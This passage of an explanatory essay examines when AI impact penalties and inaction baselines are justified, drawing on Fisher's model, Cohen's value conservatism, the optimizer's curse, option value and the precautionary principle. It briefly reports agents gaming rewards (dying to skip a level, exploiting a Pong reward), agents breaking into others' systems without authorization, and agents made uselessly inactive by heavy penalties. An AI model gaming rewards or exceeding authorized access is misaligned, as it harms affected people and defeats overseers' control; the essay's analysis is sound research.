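| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |

Fisher compared this to a microscope that is almost in focus. A tiny random turn of the knob is about as likely to sharpen the image as to blur it, but a large one will almost certainly blur it.

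The office doesn't have to be well arranged for this to hold. If z is 5 instead of 1, a random change of 0.5 still helps only 31% of the time. Because cos θ averages zero, a random change adds r² to the squared distance on average, however bad the starting point. If harm is proportional to the squared distance, random changes therefore do harm on average even in a flooded office, though the harm is slight when the changes are small. This would not hold if harm levelled off once things were bad enough, because changes for the worse would then add little harm.

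Fisher's model therefore gives designers a reason to expect large side effects to be harmful without assuming that the world is already in good order. But this reason applies only to changes in a random direction. At a distance of 1, a change of 0.5 is an improvement if it points within about 75 degrees of the best direction. Most random changes fall outside this range because they are nearly at right angles to the best direction, but someone who can see that the files are getting wet doesn't choose a direction at random. Suppose the contamination of a river is 0.5 away from its best value and the other features account for the rest of the distance. Correcting the contamination reduces the distance from 1 to √0.75, or about 0.87. A random change of the same size would help about six times in a thousand.

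Bostrom and Ord draw a similar contrast in biology. Evolution depends on useful mutations arising by chance, but a genetic engineer can work out which changes would achieve a goal. A symmetric penalty on the size of a change treats informed and random changes alike. Fisher's model supports such a penalty for side effects that nobody has examined, but not for cleaning the river, at least if the agent is right that cleaner water is better.

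The model may also underestimate how often side effects do harm, because an agent's side effects aren't random. If dumping waste saves money and the task reward doesn't mention waste, an agent that looks for the cheapest plan will tend to choose one that pollutes. Even a small side effect is then more likely to do harm than the 48% figure suggests.

### Cohen's defence of existing value

These arguments favour the present arrangement because it is evidence of what people want, or because random changes to it are risky. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that valuable things also deserve protection in their own right. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it.

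Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the view with an imaginary choice. Michelangelo has carved his *David* from a unique material and realizes that he could make an even more beautiful sculpture of Eve, but he would have to destroy *David* to reuse the material. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better. On Cohen's view, he still shouldn't make it, because he would be treating *David* as a mere container for beauty instead of valuing it as the particular sculpture it is. Cohen also recognizes personal value, which depends on a thing's relation to someone. For example, a woman may keep her wedding dress even when she could have a finer one.

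The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains Cohen's essay, expresses it as a condition for replacing x with y:

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y are the intrinsic values of the two things, and Δ(x) is the additional value that x has because it exists. If *David* is worth 10 and its additional value is 2, an *Eve* worth 11 should not replace it but an *Eve* worth 13 should. Even then, Cohen thinks we should regret the loss of *David*.

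*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses conservatism about value to answer the reversal test. Someone who rejects both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping. Both changes would then involve a loss even if the present level is not the best one. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence could still outweigh the loss. He uses "bias" for any preference for something because it is the status quo, so he can describe some status quo bias as rational.

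Nebel's comparison with love makes the view easier to accept. In the Book of Job, Job loses his children and later has ten more. Nobody thinks the new children make up for the loss of the old ones, even if the new ones are just as good. He thinks valuing a work of art or an institution can be like this, though presumably to a lesser degree.

### Does existence matter, or history?

Pugh and colleagues test Cohen's view with a second story. Michelangelo has enough material to carve *Eve* without destroying *David*. As soon as he finishes *Eve*, he thinks of an even better sculpture, which he can make only by destroying *Eve*. The case for replacing *Eve* seems much stronger than the case for replacing *David*, although both sculptures exist and are beautiful. Pugh and colleagues suggest that people want to keep *David* mainly because of its long history and place in human art.

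*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) observes that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. If this is right, old buildings and long friendships deserve special protection, but a chair that arrived yesterday doesn't. An impact penalty doesn't make this distinction, because its baseline includes everything present when the agent starts.

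*Against Conservatism About Value* objects more bluntly that Cohen's principle is status quo bias in the form of a theory. If people's intuitions about *David* come from a known bias, they are poor evidence for the principle. But if people just preferred whatever exists, they should be as reluctant to lose *Eve*, the second sculpture, as to lose *David*. Most of us are less reluctant to lose *Eve*, which suggests that the intuition about *David* depends on more than its existence. This partly answers the charge of bias, but it supports a principle about history better than it supports Cohen's.

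Bader objects that a replacement would also have additional value once it existed. Before the exchange, *David* counts for 12 and the possible *Eve* for 11, so Michelangelo should keep *David*. After the exchange, *Eve* counts for 13, more than the 12 he lost. He should therefore dread the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Cohen could exclude from the decision the additional value of things that don't yet exist, but Bader sees no reason to exclude it when someone looks back.

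The view can also protect mistakes. Suppose a third sculpture would be worth 12.5. It should replace *David*, because the gain of 2.5 is more than 2. But if somebody has already mistakenly replaced *David* with the *Eve* worth 11, the third sculpture would add only 1.5, so *Eve* should stay. The stepwise inaction baseline similarly protects an agent's past mistakes.

Bader also asks how the view applies to bad things. If existing makes good things more valuable, perhaps it also makes bad things worse. A leak with a value of −10 would then count as −12, and we should prefer to replace it with a new leak worth −11. Once it existed, the new leak would count as −13, so we should prefer to replace it with another worth −12, and so on, with each leak worse than the last. To avoid this result, Cohen would have to apply the bias only to good things and explain why.

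Nebel limits his principle to valuable things, so it gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. He acknowledges that many situations contain both good and bad, as in Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, with its pyramids and its slavery. Nebel thinks that in most such cases ending the injustice matters more than preserving the valuable thing, though we may have reason to regret what we lose. By this standard, a fishing tradition that depends on a contaminated river might deserve protection, though the contamination does not.

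### Existing things and the default course

Cohen's view is a poor justification for an inaction baseline, because existing things need protection both from the agent and from what happens if it does nothing. Nebel notes that leaving things alone sometimes destroys something valuable, and Bader reports that Cohen's view can require people to preserve a thing as well as refrain from destroying it. If *David* were about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, someone who valued it in Cohen's way would take it off. But in the inaction baseline the sculpture breaks, so neither a symmetric nor a loss-only penalty would encourage an agent to rescue it.

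The default course also brings new things into existence. Suppose a painter will paint a mural on a blank wall next week unless the agent builds shelves there. The inaction baseline includes the mural. As Bader interprets him, Cohen extends the bias to future things, but only to those that will exist whichever option we choose. The mural will exist only if the agent leaves the wall alone, so Cohen's bias gives no reason to prefer it to the shelves. There may be other reasons to let the painter work, such as her agreement with the wall's owner.

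A starting-state baseline fits Cohen's view better, since it would count the fall of *David* as a change. If the penalty applied only to losses, the agent would have a reason to save the sculpture and no reason to resist improvements that involve no loss. But it would also have a reason to keep sushi from a customer, though nobody needs to cherish a particular piece. To follow Cohen, a designer would have to list the things that are valuable enough to conserve.

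Even such a list might not be enough. Suppose an agent smashes a vase and puts a perfect copy in its place. If the agent's description of the room records only the position and condition of each vase, the state is the same before and after the exchange, so any deviation measure gives a penalty of zero, even though for Cohen the original vase is gone. The designer could give each vase its own label, but would have to decide which objects should get one, since hardly anyone minds if an agent replaces a light bulb.

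Cohen also claims that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them, which is the part of his view closest to an inaction baseline. Nebel quotes his remark that "the attitude of universal mastery over everything is repugnant". An agent that kept improving its surroundings would seem to have this attitude. But Cohen says that only *some* things are given, while the default course includes everything that would happen without the agent, such as a roof continuing to leak, which is hard to count as something we should accept.

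### Plans that depend on present conditions

People can have good reason to keep an arrangement that has no special value. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The genie would reverse the signs, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Nebel expects that many people would then see no reason to prefer the left. In the real world, Britain has good reason to stay on the left because its drivers and roads suit that side, and France has equally good reason to stay on the right, even if neither side is better.

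Transition costs of this kind can answer the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord reply that society bears them only once, but this reply is weaker for an agent that makes improvements all the time. If the agent moved the office stationery to a slightly better place every night, each move might be worthwhile by itself, but the staff would have to search for it every morning. Stable conditions, even when they aren't ideal, let people stop thinking about them. Nebel says he always cycles the same way to a given place, though it may not be the best route, because he would rather not think about it each time.

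People base their plans on what they expect to happen, which may differ from how things are now. A customer who has ordered sushi expects it to arrive, and a farmer may plan to plant after the river's usual spring flood. An agent that held everything at its starting state would upset both plans, while one that used the inaction baseline would let the sushi arrive and the river flood. But the default course can also upset plans when it includes something people didn't expect, such as a leak from a cracked pipe. If they planned for a river at 50 and the leak will raise it to 70, respect for their plans is a reason to install the filter.

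Respect for plans may also require only a delay. Suppose lowering a weir would bring a benefit of 3 every year, but doing it in August would ruin a crop worth 10. Over ten years, the benefit is worth more than the crop. But if the agent announces the change in winter, the farmer can plant something else and perhaps lose nothing. An ordinary impact penalty doesn't reflect this difference, because the water level changes by the same amount in both cases. A rule requiring the agent to give notice would protect the farmer better.

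### Who may change the river?

A guest who finds a house too cold may still leave the thermostat alone because the house belongs to someone else, and she would do the same if it were too hot. She rejects both changes without thinking that the present temperature is best. This isn't evidence of status quo bias, because the reversal test is about consequences and her reason is that the decision isn't hers.

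Pugh and colleagues consider a similar alternative to Cohen's account of the wedding dress: perhaps the woman should keep it simply because it is *her* dress, whatever its value. They pursue Cohen's account instead, noting that he criticized the principle of self-ownership behind prominent theories of this kind. But a water board's authority over a river doesn't have to depend on self-ownership. It could come from a law, or from a procedure in which the river's users have a say.

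Someone could use an objection about authority to hide a bias, so we should ask whether permission would remove the objection. If the owner asks the guest to turn up the heating, the guest has no reason left to refuse. If the water board asks the agent to clean the river and a resident still objects, the resident must think either that the river should stay at 50 or that the board had no right to decide. A resident who thinks it should stay at 50 still has to answer the reversal test.

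An impact penalty applies to authorized and unauthorized changes alike. The task reward can partly make up for this. If the board wants the river cleaned, it can make cleaning the agent's task, and the penalty will discourage only the changes that nobody requested. But whoever sets the task may not have authority over the river. In the earlier example, the agent's penalty for polluting the river by 20 units was 2 points. If the factory's owner offers a reward of 3 points for dumping waste, the agent will dump it. The penalty allows any change to the river that brings a large enough reward, but people don't normally acquire the right to change other people's surroundings by earning enough from it.

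The agent might do better to ask. Shah and colleagues suggest that when Alice's instructions conflict with the preferences the robot has inferred, the robot could tell her so and ask for more information. Lindner and colleagues mention a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI system asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. That question is closer to the guest's concern, but the overseer must also be entitled to permit the change. Alice can let the robot move her own vase, but her permission isn't enough for it to alter a river she shares with a town.

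When there are many owners, the rule for giving permission also matters. If every user of the river must agree to a change, the upstream factory can veto the cleaning, and the default course prevails because one user profits from it. A majority vote would remove the veto but might allow the town to flood a farmer's field. The argument from authority is therefore strongest where a body can represent the people affected and decide in time. If the water board meets only once a year, an agent that waits for its permission may leave people downstream with dirty water for months.

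## When uncertainty justifies staying near the default

Waiting for the water board leaves the river dirty in the meantime, but an agent that acts at once may be wrong about the effects. For example, a filter might remove something the fish need. But Bostrom and Ord argue that such uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

A designer who uses uncertainty to justify an impact penalty has to explain why we should expect an agent's errors to do more harm than good. Large random changes usually do harm, but an agent chooses plans for their high scores rather than at random. The designer therefore has to show what is wrong with the scores or with choosing the highest-scoring plan.

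### Rewards that leave things out

Reward misspecification occurs when designers write a reward function that differs from what they want. Turner and colleagues mention an agent that died on purpose to avoid a video game level where points were harder to earn, and another that hit a Pong ball back and forth forever because this exploited an error in its learned reward. Designers may have too little time to write a better function, or they may not know which of two outcomes is preferable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that the problem is fundamental, not just a result of poor engineering. It compares reward functions with contracts, which are also incomplete. Human employees fill many of the gaps in their contracts by considering what their community thinks is wrong, and AI systems would need some technical means of doing the same.

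A designer who doubts the reward can give the impact penalty more weight, but too much weight stops the agent from doing its task. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues scale the penalty so that losing all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals reduces the reward by the weight, λ. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue anything, so the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never completes the task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively. This reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

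However, doubt about the reward doesn't by itself justify a positive weight. If the reward leaves out the river, the agent might pollute it or might clean it by accident. The designer needs a reason to think pollution is more likely than cleanup.

### Why the omitted things get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to stay near the default. In its mathematical model, the world has L attributes, and a person would like more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward function that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score step by step, as far as it can.

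If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled yet.

This might be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimization eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, whatever the starting state was. The conditions are roughly that moving the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

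The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the reward includes only those two. The table applies this constraint to a made-up starting state, with the system trading the attributes off evenly.

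| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | Value to the designer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot does good at first, but by the third row it has undone all of that, and in the last step it gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being to raise its score by 0.14.

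This answers the reversal test without claiming that the starting state is best, since the designer knows that 20 is better than 16. The starting state deserves some protection because nobody has yet sacrificed its diversity and well-being for a higher score. How much protection it deserves depends on how good it is. If all four attributes had started at 2, for a total of 8, the designer would still have been better off at the end than at the start, because no attribute can fall below 0 in this example.

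The model also supports a remedy similar to an impact penalty. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant and its reward function matches the person's preferences over the others, any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Their proof keeps the omitted attributes constant, but preventing them from falling would be enough, since the person never minds having more of them. So the model gives no reason to prefer a symmetric penalty to a loss-only one. It also gives no reason to prefer an inaction baseline to a starting-state baseline, because nothing in the model changes unless the robot changes it.

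A designer who plans for the worst case gets a more extreme result. Switching the robot off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome, because the robot might otherwise destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying, and then assume that the robot lowers omitted attributes only to raise its score. Switching off is safe in their model because the world then stays as it is, but it would not be safe if the robot were repairing a leak.

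### How bad is an outcome nobody wanted?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares the outcome of not deploying an agent to an outcome unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, players can build cities out of blocks. Most possible arrangements of the blocks contain no city, so rearranging the world without regard to the players' wishes would almost certainly destroy what they had built.

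The paper also calculates the difference for a small grid in which people have been moving towards a square they like. Not deploying the agent is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for the unrelated outcome. About 4.1 of this comes from the position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they will still make. These numbers depend on the assumption that people's activity tends to improve things. The paper acknowledges that the comparison could reverse if people made things worse, but calls such cases contrived. That seems fair for a city as a whole but not for every part of it, such as a river that a factory is polluting.

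### The optimizer's curse

Even if a reward omits nothing, an agent can be wrong about how well a plan will turn out. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are correct on average. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its value was greatly overestimated. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model that fits its training data very well does worse on new data.

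Suppose three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the chosen option will be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2. It is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that if the true values of three options are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option has a 73% chance of being chosen. (Their original paper had given 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.)

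The optimizer's curse is an overestimate of a decision's value, not a bad decision, as Gelman (2026) explains in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. If three options are all worth 0, someone who picks one and is disappointed could not have chosen better.

The curse can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are wrong by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so anyone who chooses the box labeled 60 gets 5 fewer coins than the accurately labeled box contains. An agent may be in a similar position if its predictions about doing nothing are much more reliable than its predictions about its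 plans. But the accurately labeled box is the better choice only because the others contain fewer coins. If they each contained 55, choosing it just because its label was reliable would be a mistake.

### Ten plans and the option of doing nothing

The following example applies Smith and Winkler's reasoning to an agent. The agent has ten plans, and doing nothing is worth 0. A plan's true value is how good people would judge its results to be. These values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's estimates add random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and it always carries out the plan with the highest estimate.

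The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The chosen plan therefore has an expected estimate of m + 1.54√(1 + σ²) and an expected true value of m + 1.54/√(1 + σ²). More noise raises the chosen plan's expected estimate and lowers its expected true value.

| Noise (σ) | Estimate if plans average 0 | True value if plans average 0 | Estimate if plans average −1 | True value if plans average −1 |
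| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 | 3.87 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 15.46 | 0.15 | 14.46 | −0.85 |

If the plans average 0, acting is better than doing nothing however noisy the estimates are. With extremely noisy estimates the agent is in effect choosing at random, and a random plan is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. If the plans average −1, a random plan loses 1 on average, so acting is better only if the estimates are accurate enough to make up for that loss. In this example, that requires σ to be below about 1.17.

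Noise therefore justifies staying near the default only when the average plan is worse than the default, and the default may itself be bad. For example, if a leak makes doing nothing worth −1, the agent does better by acting even with σ at 3, since its chosen plan is worth −0.51.

Considering more plans improves the outcome in this example. With 1,000 plans that average −1 and σ still at 3, the chosen plan is worth slightly more than 0, because some plans are very good and a high estimate is some evidence, though weak, of a high value. In the recommendation example, a more thorough search eventually makes the outcome worse, because the robot gets its highest scores by using up what the designer values. As agents become better at finding high-scoring plans, misspecification may therefore be a stronger reason for a penalty than noise.

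### Could the agent correct its own estimates?

Smith and Winkler propose to remove the curse by treating each estimate as uncertain evidence and combining it with what one already knows about such options. In the example with ten plans, a plan with an estimate of V has a corrected value of

m + (V − m)/(1 + σ²)

If the plans average −1 and σ is 3, an estimate of 4 is adjusted to −0.5, so the agent should do nothing. In general, the best plan is worth carrying out only if its estimate is above −mσ², where m is the plans' average. When m is −1, this threshold is 9 if σ is 3 and 1 if σ is 1. When m is 0, the threshold is 0.

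An agent that knew these figures would need no impact penalty. With σ at 3, it would remain inactive more than 99% of the time. With σ at 1, it would act about 56% of the time and gain about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.09 if it always acted. A penalty would only stop it from carrying out worthwhile plans.

The threshold also helps show how the penalty's weight should depend on the designer's doubts. If the penalty is the same for any departure from doing nothing, its ideal size is −mσ², which is how far the average plan falls below the default multiplied by the variance of the noise. This is zero if either factor is zero, so a designer who is very unsure of the agent's estimates but thinks its plans are no worse than the default on average should set the penalty to zero.

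The correction changes whether the best of the ten plans looks better than doing nothing, but it doesn't change their order here, because all the estimates are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, similarly separates identifying the best option from estimating its value, and finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

The case for a penalty therefore depends on whether designers can trust the agent to make the correction. To make it, the agent needs to know the average value of its plans and the amount of noise. If it believes its plans average 0 when they average −1, its threshold will be 0, and it will act almost as often as an agent that makes no correction.

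A company that runs many similar experiments can estimate these figures well, because it can learn how much the results usually vary. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their correction reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were wrong. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, which is about choosing among charitable projects, argues that such corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. An agent considering a kind of plan nobody has tried is closer to facing that kind of uncertainty.

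Greater intelligence might not solve the problem. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader hoped the problem would be less serious for a superintelligence than for a human. Another expected it to be about as serious for both, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

Misspecification is harder still for the agent to correct. The recommendation system could predict revenue and engagement perfectly. Its score would then always match its estimates, so its results would give it no reason to lower them. The error is the difference between the score and what the designer wants, and the agent observes only the score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes the related point that designers who give an agent its initial beliefs should evaluate it using their own beliefs or a third party's, because the agent's initial beliefs are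 part of what they need to evaluate.

Designers don't know the average or the noise either, so they have to guess them to set the penalty. But they can start with a penalty that is probably too high, notice that the agent does nothing useful, and lower it. If they rely on an overconfident agent to correct itself, they may not find out about the mistake until the agent has acted. This advantage is smaller if doing nothing has bad consequences. It is also smaller if the agent calculates the penalty with the same faulty model of the world it uses to plan, because it may then fail to predict the side effects it should avoid.

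In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems without authorization during security tests. These incidents show that capable agents sometimes choose harmful plans nobody asked for, but we can't infer from them how bad an agent's plans are on average, because companies have much less reason to report plans that turned out well.

### When the penalty should come down

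Designers can estimate the plans' average value and the noise in an agent's estimates by comparing its predictions with the results. In the example with ten plans, the expected gap between the estimate and the true value is 1.09 when σ is 1 and 4.38 when σ is 3, whatever the plans average. Suppose an agent predicts 3.87 on average and achieves −0.51. The gap of 4.38 implies that σ is 3, and with that σ, a result of −0.51 implies that the plans average −1. If the agent's estimates improve until σ is 1, the ideal charge falls from 9 to 1, and at a σ of 0.5 it is 0.25. If the agent instead considers better plans and their average rises to 0, the charge should disappear even if the estimates are still noisy.

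This evidence is useful only if people judge the results, because the agent's work will score highly on a misspecified reward whether or not it did any good. They may also have to wait, because some damage takes years to appear. The evidence also has to come from similar plans, so a hundred successful filter installations don't show that people should trust an agent with a dam. The agent's designers would have reason to reduce the penalty for installing filters and keep it for changes they know less about.

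Designers can also lower the penalty if they can correct the agent quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who updates the robot's reward at regular intervals. In each round, the reward covers the attributes the person would most and least like to increase, relative to the resources they use, and the robot keeps all the others constant. Under the model's assumptions, this process leads to the best possible state. An omitted attribute stays fixed only until the person decides that changing it would help. But the person must notice what is getting worse and still be able to change the reward.

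A high penalty can prevent designers from getting the evidence they need to lower it. If the agent never cleans a river, nobody finds out whether it cleans rivers well. Designers could ask it to predict the results of several plans and have people carry out some of them, or let it clean a short stretch of the river where they can undo a mistake. If the predictions are accurate and people are pleased with the results, uncertainty about the agent becomes a weaker reason for the penalty, and designers who keep the penalty as high as before need a different reason for it.

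## When irreversibility justifies restraint, and when it demands action

Irreversibility may be one reason to favour inaction. Even if an agent's plans are good on average and its estimates are accurate, people may be wise to postpone a change they could never undo until they know more about its effects. Economists have worked out how to calculate the value of such a delay, but the result doesn't always favour leaving things alone, because some things disappear for good if nobody acts.

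### What an open choice is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues choices that people can still reverse. If information will arrive later, people can use it only if they haven't already made an irreversible change.

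Suppose a town can clear a wetland to build houses. (The numbers in this example and the next are made up.) Clearing it now is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8, so its expected value is +1. If the town had to decide today once and for all, it should clear the wetland. But a survey next year will reveal which outcome to expect. Waiting for the survey would reduce the gain from clearing to 8, because people would go without the houses for a year. Half the time the survey is favourable, and the town clears the wetland and gains 8. Otherwise it leaves the wetland alone and loses nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of +4.

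Now suppose a species of snail will die out this year unless someone pays 1 to protect it. Later research will show, again with equal chances, that the species is worth either 10, perhaps because it yields a medicine, or 0.

| Choice | If the news is good | If the news is bad | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the wetland now | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait for the survey | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Protect the snail now | 9 | −1 | 4 |
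| Let the snail die out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the better choice avoids a permanent loss while the facts are still unknown. That means doing nothing to the wetland this year but acting in the case of the snail.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the value of keeping a choice open:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

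Here B₀ is the later benefit of leaving the wetland alone, B₁ is the later benefit of clearing it, and E is the expected value. The first term is the expected benefit if the town learns the facts and then picks the better option, and the second is the expected benefit if it picks whichever option looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because a town that learns the facts can still do what it would have done without them. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, unlike an older concept that economists called by the same name.

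For the wetland, B₀ is 0 and B₁ is 8 or −10, so the option value is 4 − 0, or 4. The town's gain from being able to wait is smaller, since without the survey it would have cleared the wetland at once for an expected 1. That gain is 3. (Fisher presents the two quantities as equivalent, but in general they agree only if the town would have left the wetland alone this year even without the survey.)

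By this formula, the option value of the snail is zero. Protecting it is worth 4 whether or not anyone learns the snail's value, because the town has no later decision to make. The two examples become mirror images if keeping the snail alive also costs 6 next year, after the research is complete. A town that had to commit to both payments now would spend 7 to get an expected 5, so it should let the snail die. But a town that can pay 1 now and decide about the 6 later will pay the 6 only if the news is good. It has an equal chance of gaining 3 or losing 1, for an expected gain of 1, so acting this year is worthwhile only because it keeps a choice open.

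Anyone who opposes clearing the wetland because the loss would be permanent should therefore also be willing to pay to save the snail. Someone who cites irreversibility against actions but never against omissions should have to explain the difference, as they would under the reversal test.

### When the argument works

The argument for waiting fails if nothing new will come to light. If the survey has a chance p of producing a result, waiting is worth 4p, because without a result the town would do best to leave the wetland alone. Waiting is better than clearing at once only if p is above a quarter. The value of waiting also depends on how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which people learn the consequences of development whether or not they develop anything. If the town could learn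 only by draining part of the wetland, it would learn nothing by waiting. It might do better to drain a tenth now and decide about the rest next year. If costs and benefits are proportional to area, that plan is worth 3.7, although it destroys some of the wetland.

Waiting also makes sense only if the delay doesn't lose too much. The town should wait as long as the loss from a year without houses is below 8, because at 8 waiting is worth (10 − 8)/2 = 1, the same as clearing now. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, observes that delay often reduces benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the only chance to act. The town has only one chance to protect the snail. If the snail could survive another year without help, the town would do better to wait for the research and spend 1 on protection only if the news was good, which is worth 4.5. It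 has to spend the 1 now because the snail will be gone by next year.

Finally, the choice that the argument opposes must be harder to undo than the alternative. If the town could restore a cleared wetland and keep the total loss from a mistake below 2, it should clear the wetland at once and restore it later if necessary. The essay notes that reversibility is a matter of degree, since some effects fade on their own and others go away only with effort.

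Restraint can have irreversible costs too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Similarly, if a town builds a treatment plant for a polluted river and then finds that nobody minds the pollution, it can switch the plant off but can't recover the money. But if it doesn't build the plant and the river's fish die out, that loss is permanent too. Which mistake is worse depends on how large each loss is, so neither building nor waiting is always the cautious choice.

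### The precautionary principle

Environmental law often deals with irreversible harm through the precautionary principle. A well-known version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This version calls for timely action, while stronger versions prohibit an action until someone has shown that it is safe, which is closer to the idea behind an impact penalty.

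The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Inaction carries risks as well, so a principle that forbids every risk of serious harm forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects and leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. His explanations include loss aversion and a belief that nature is benevolent, so that harm comes mainly from interfering with it.

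Defenders reply that the principle can be consistent if people state it more precisely. In his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution not also forbid it. People first have to specify how serious a harm must be and how good the evidence for it. They then reject any precaution that would itself threaten harm of that kind, on evidence of that quality. If the harm is the permanent loss of an ecosystem, leaving the wetland alone for a year passes, since the town can still build the houses later. Doing nothing about the snail would fail if the harm were the permanent loss of a species.

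This reply seems to save the principle, but only by giving up any preference for inaction as such. It also leaves some cases undecided. If the only way to save the snail were to flood a valley containing another rare species, each option would threaten the same kind of harm, and people would have to compare the losses.

They would also have to decide which losses count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique, such as a species. The choice of definition has practical consequences for an AI agent. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could affect the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds and so cause a different child to be born. According to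 Lindner and colleagues, an agent in such a sensitive environment either does nothing, because every ordinary action has a large impact, or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. The agent therefore needs a description of the world that leaves out most of its irreversible effects.

### The wetland and the snail under a reachability penalty

Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, so it seems to measure lost options. The wetland example can test how well it follows the economists' reasoning. Suppose the agent's description of the world is suitably coarse, and half of the possible states contain the wetland. Clearing the wetland makes those states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 before scaling and 5 with a scaling parameter of 10.

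If the agent ignores the survey and compares clearing now with never clearing, the penalty corrects its mistake. Clearing now scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent leaves the wetland alone. If the survey results are good, clearing scores 8 − 5 = 3, and the agent goes ahead. Any penalty between 1 and 8 has this effect. But an agent that plans ahead with the right reward needs no penalty here, because it can calculate that waiting is worth 4.

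Designers use penalties mainly because the reward may leave something out. Suppose the reward counts the houses but none of the harm to the wetland, so that clearing the wetland earns 10 now or 8 next year whatever the survey finds. The agent will clear it now if the penalty is below 10, and won't clear it in either year if the penalty is above 10. No fixed penalty makes the agent wait for the survey and then act on the result, because the result doesn't affect its score. Delay is useful only if the designers read the survey themselves and change the reward or the penalty.

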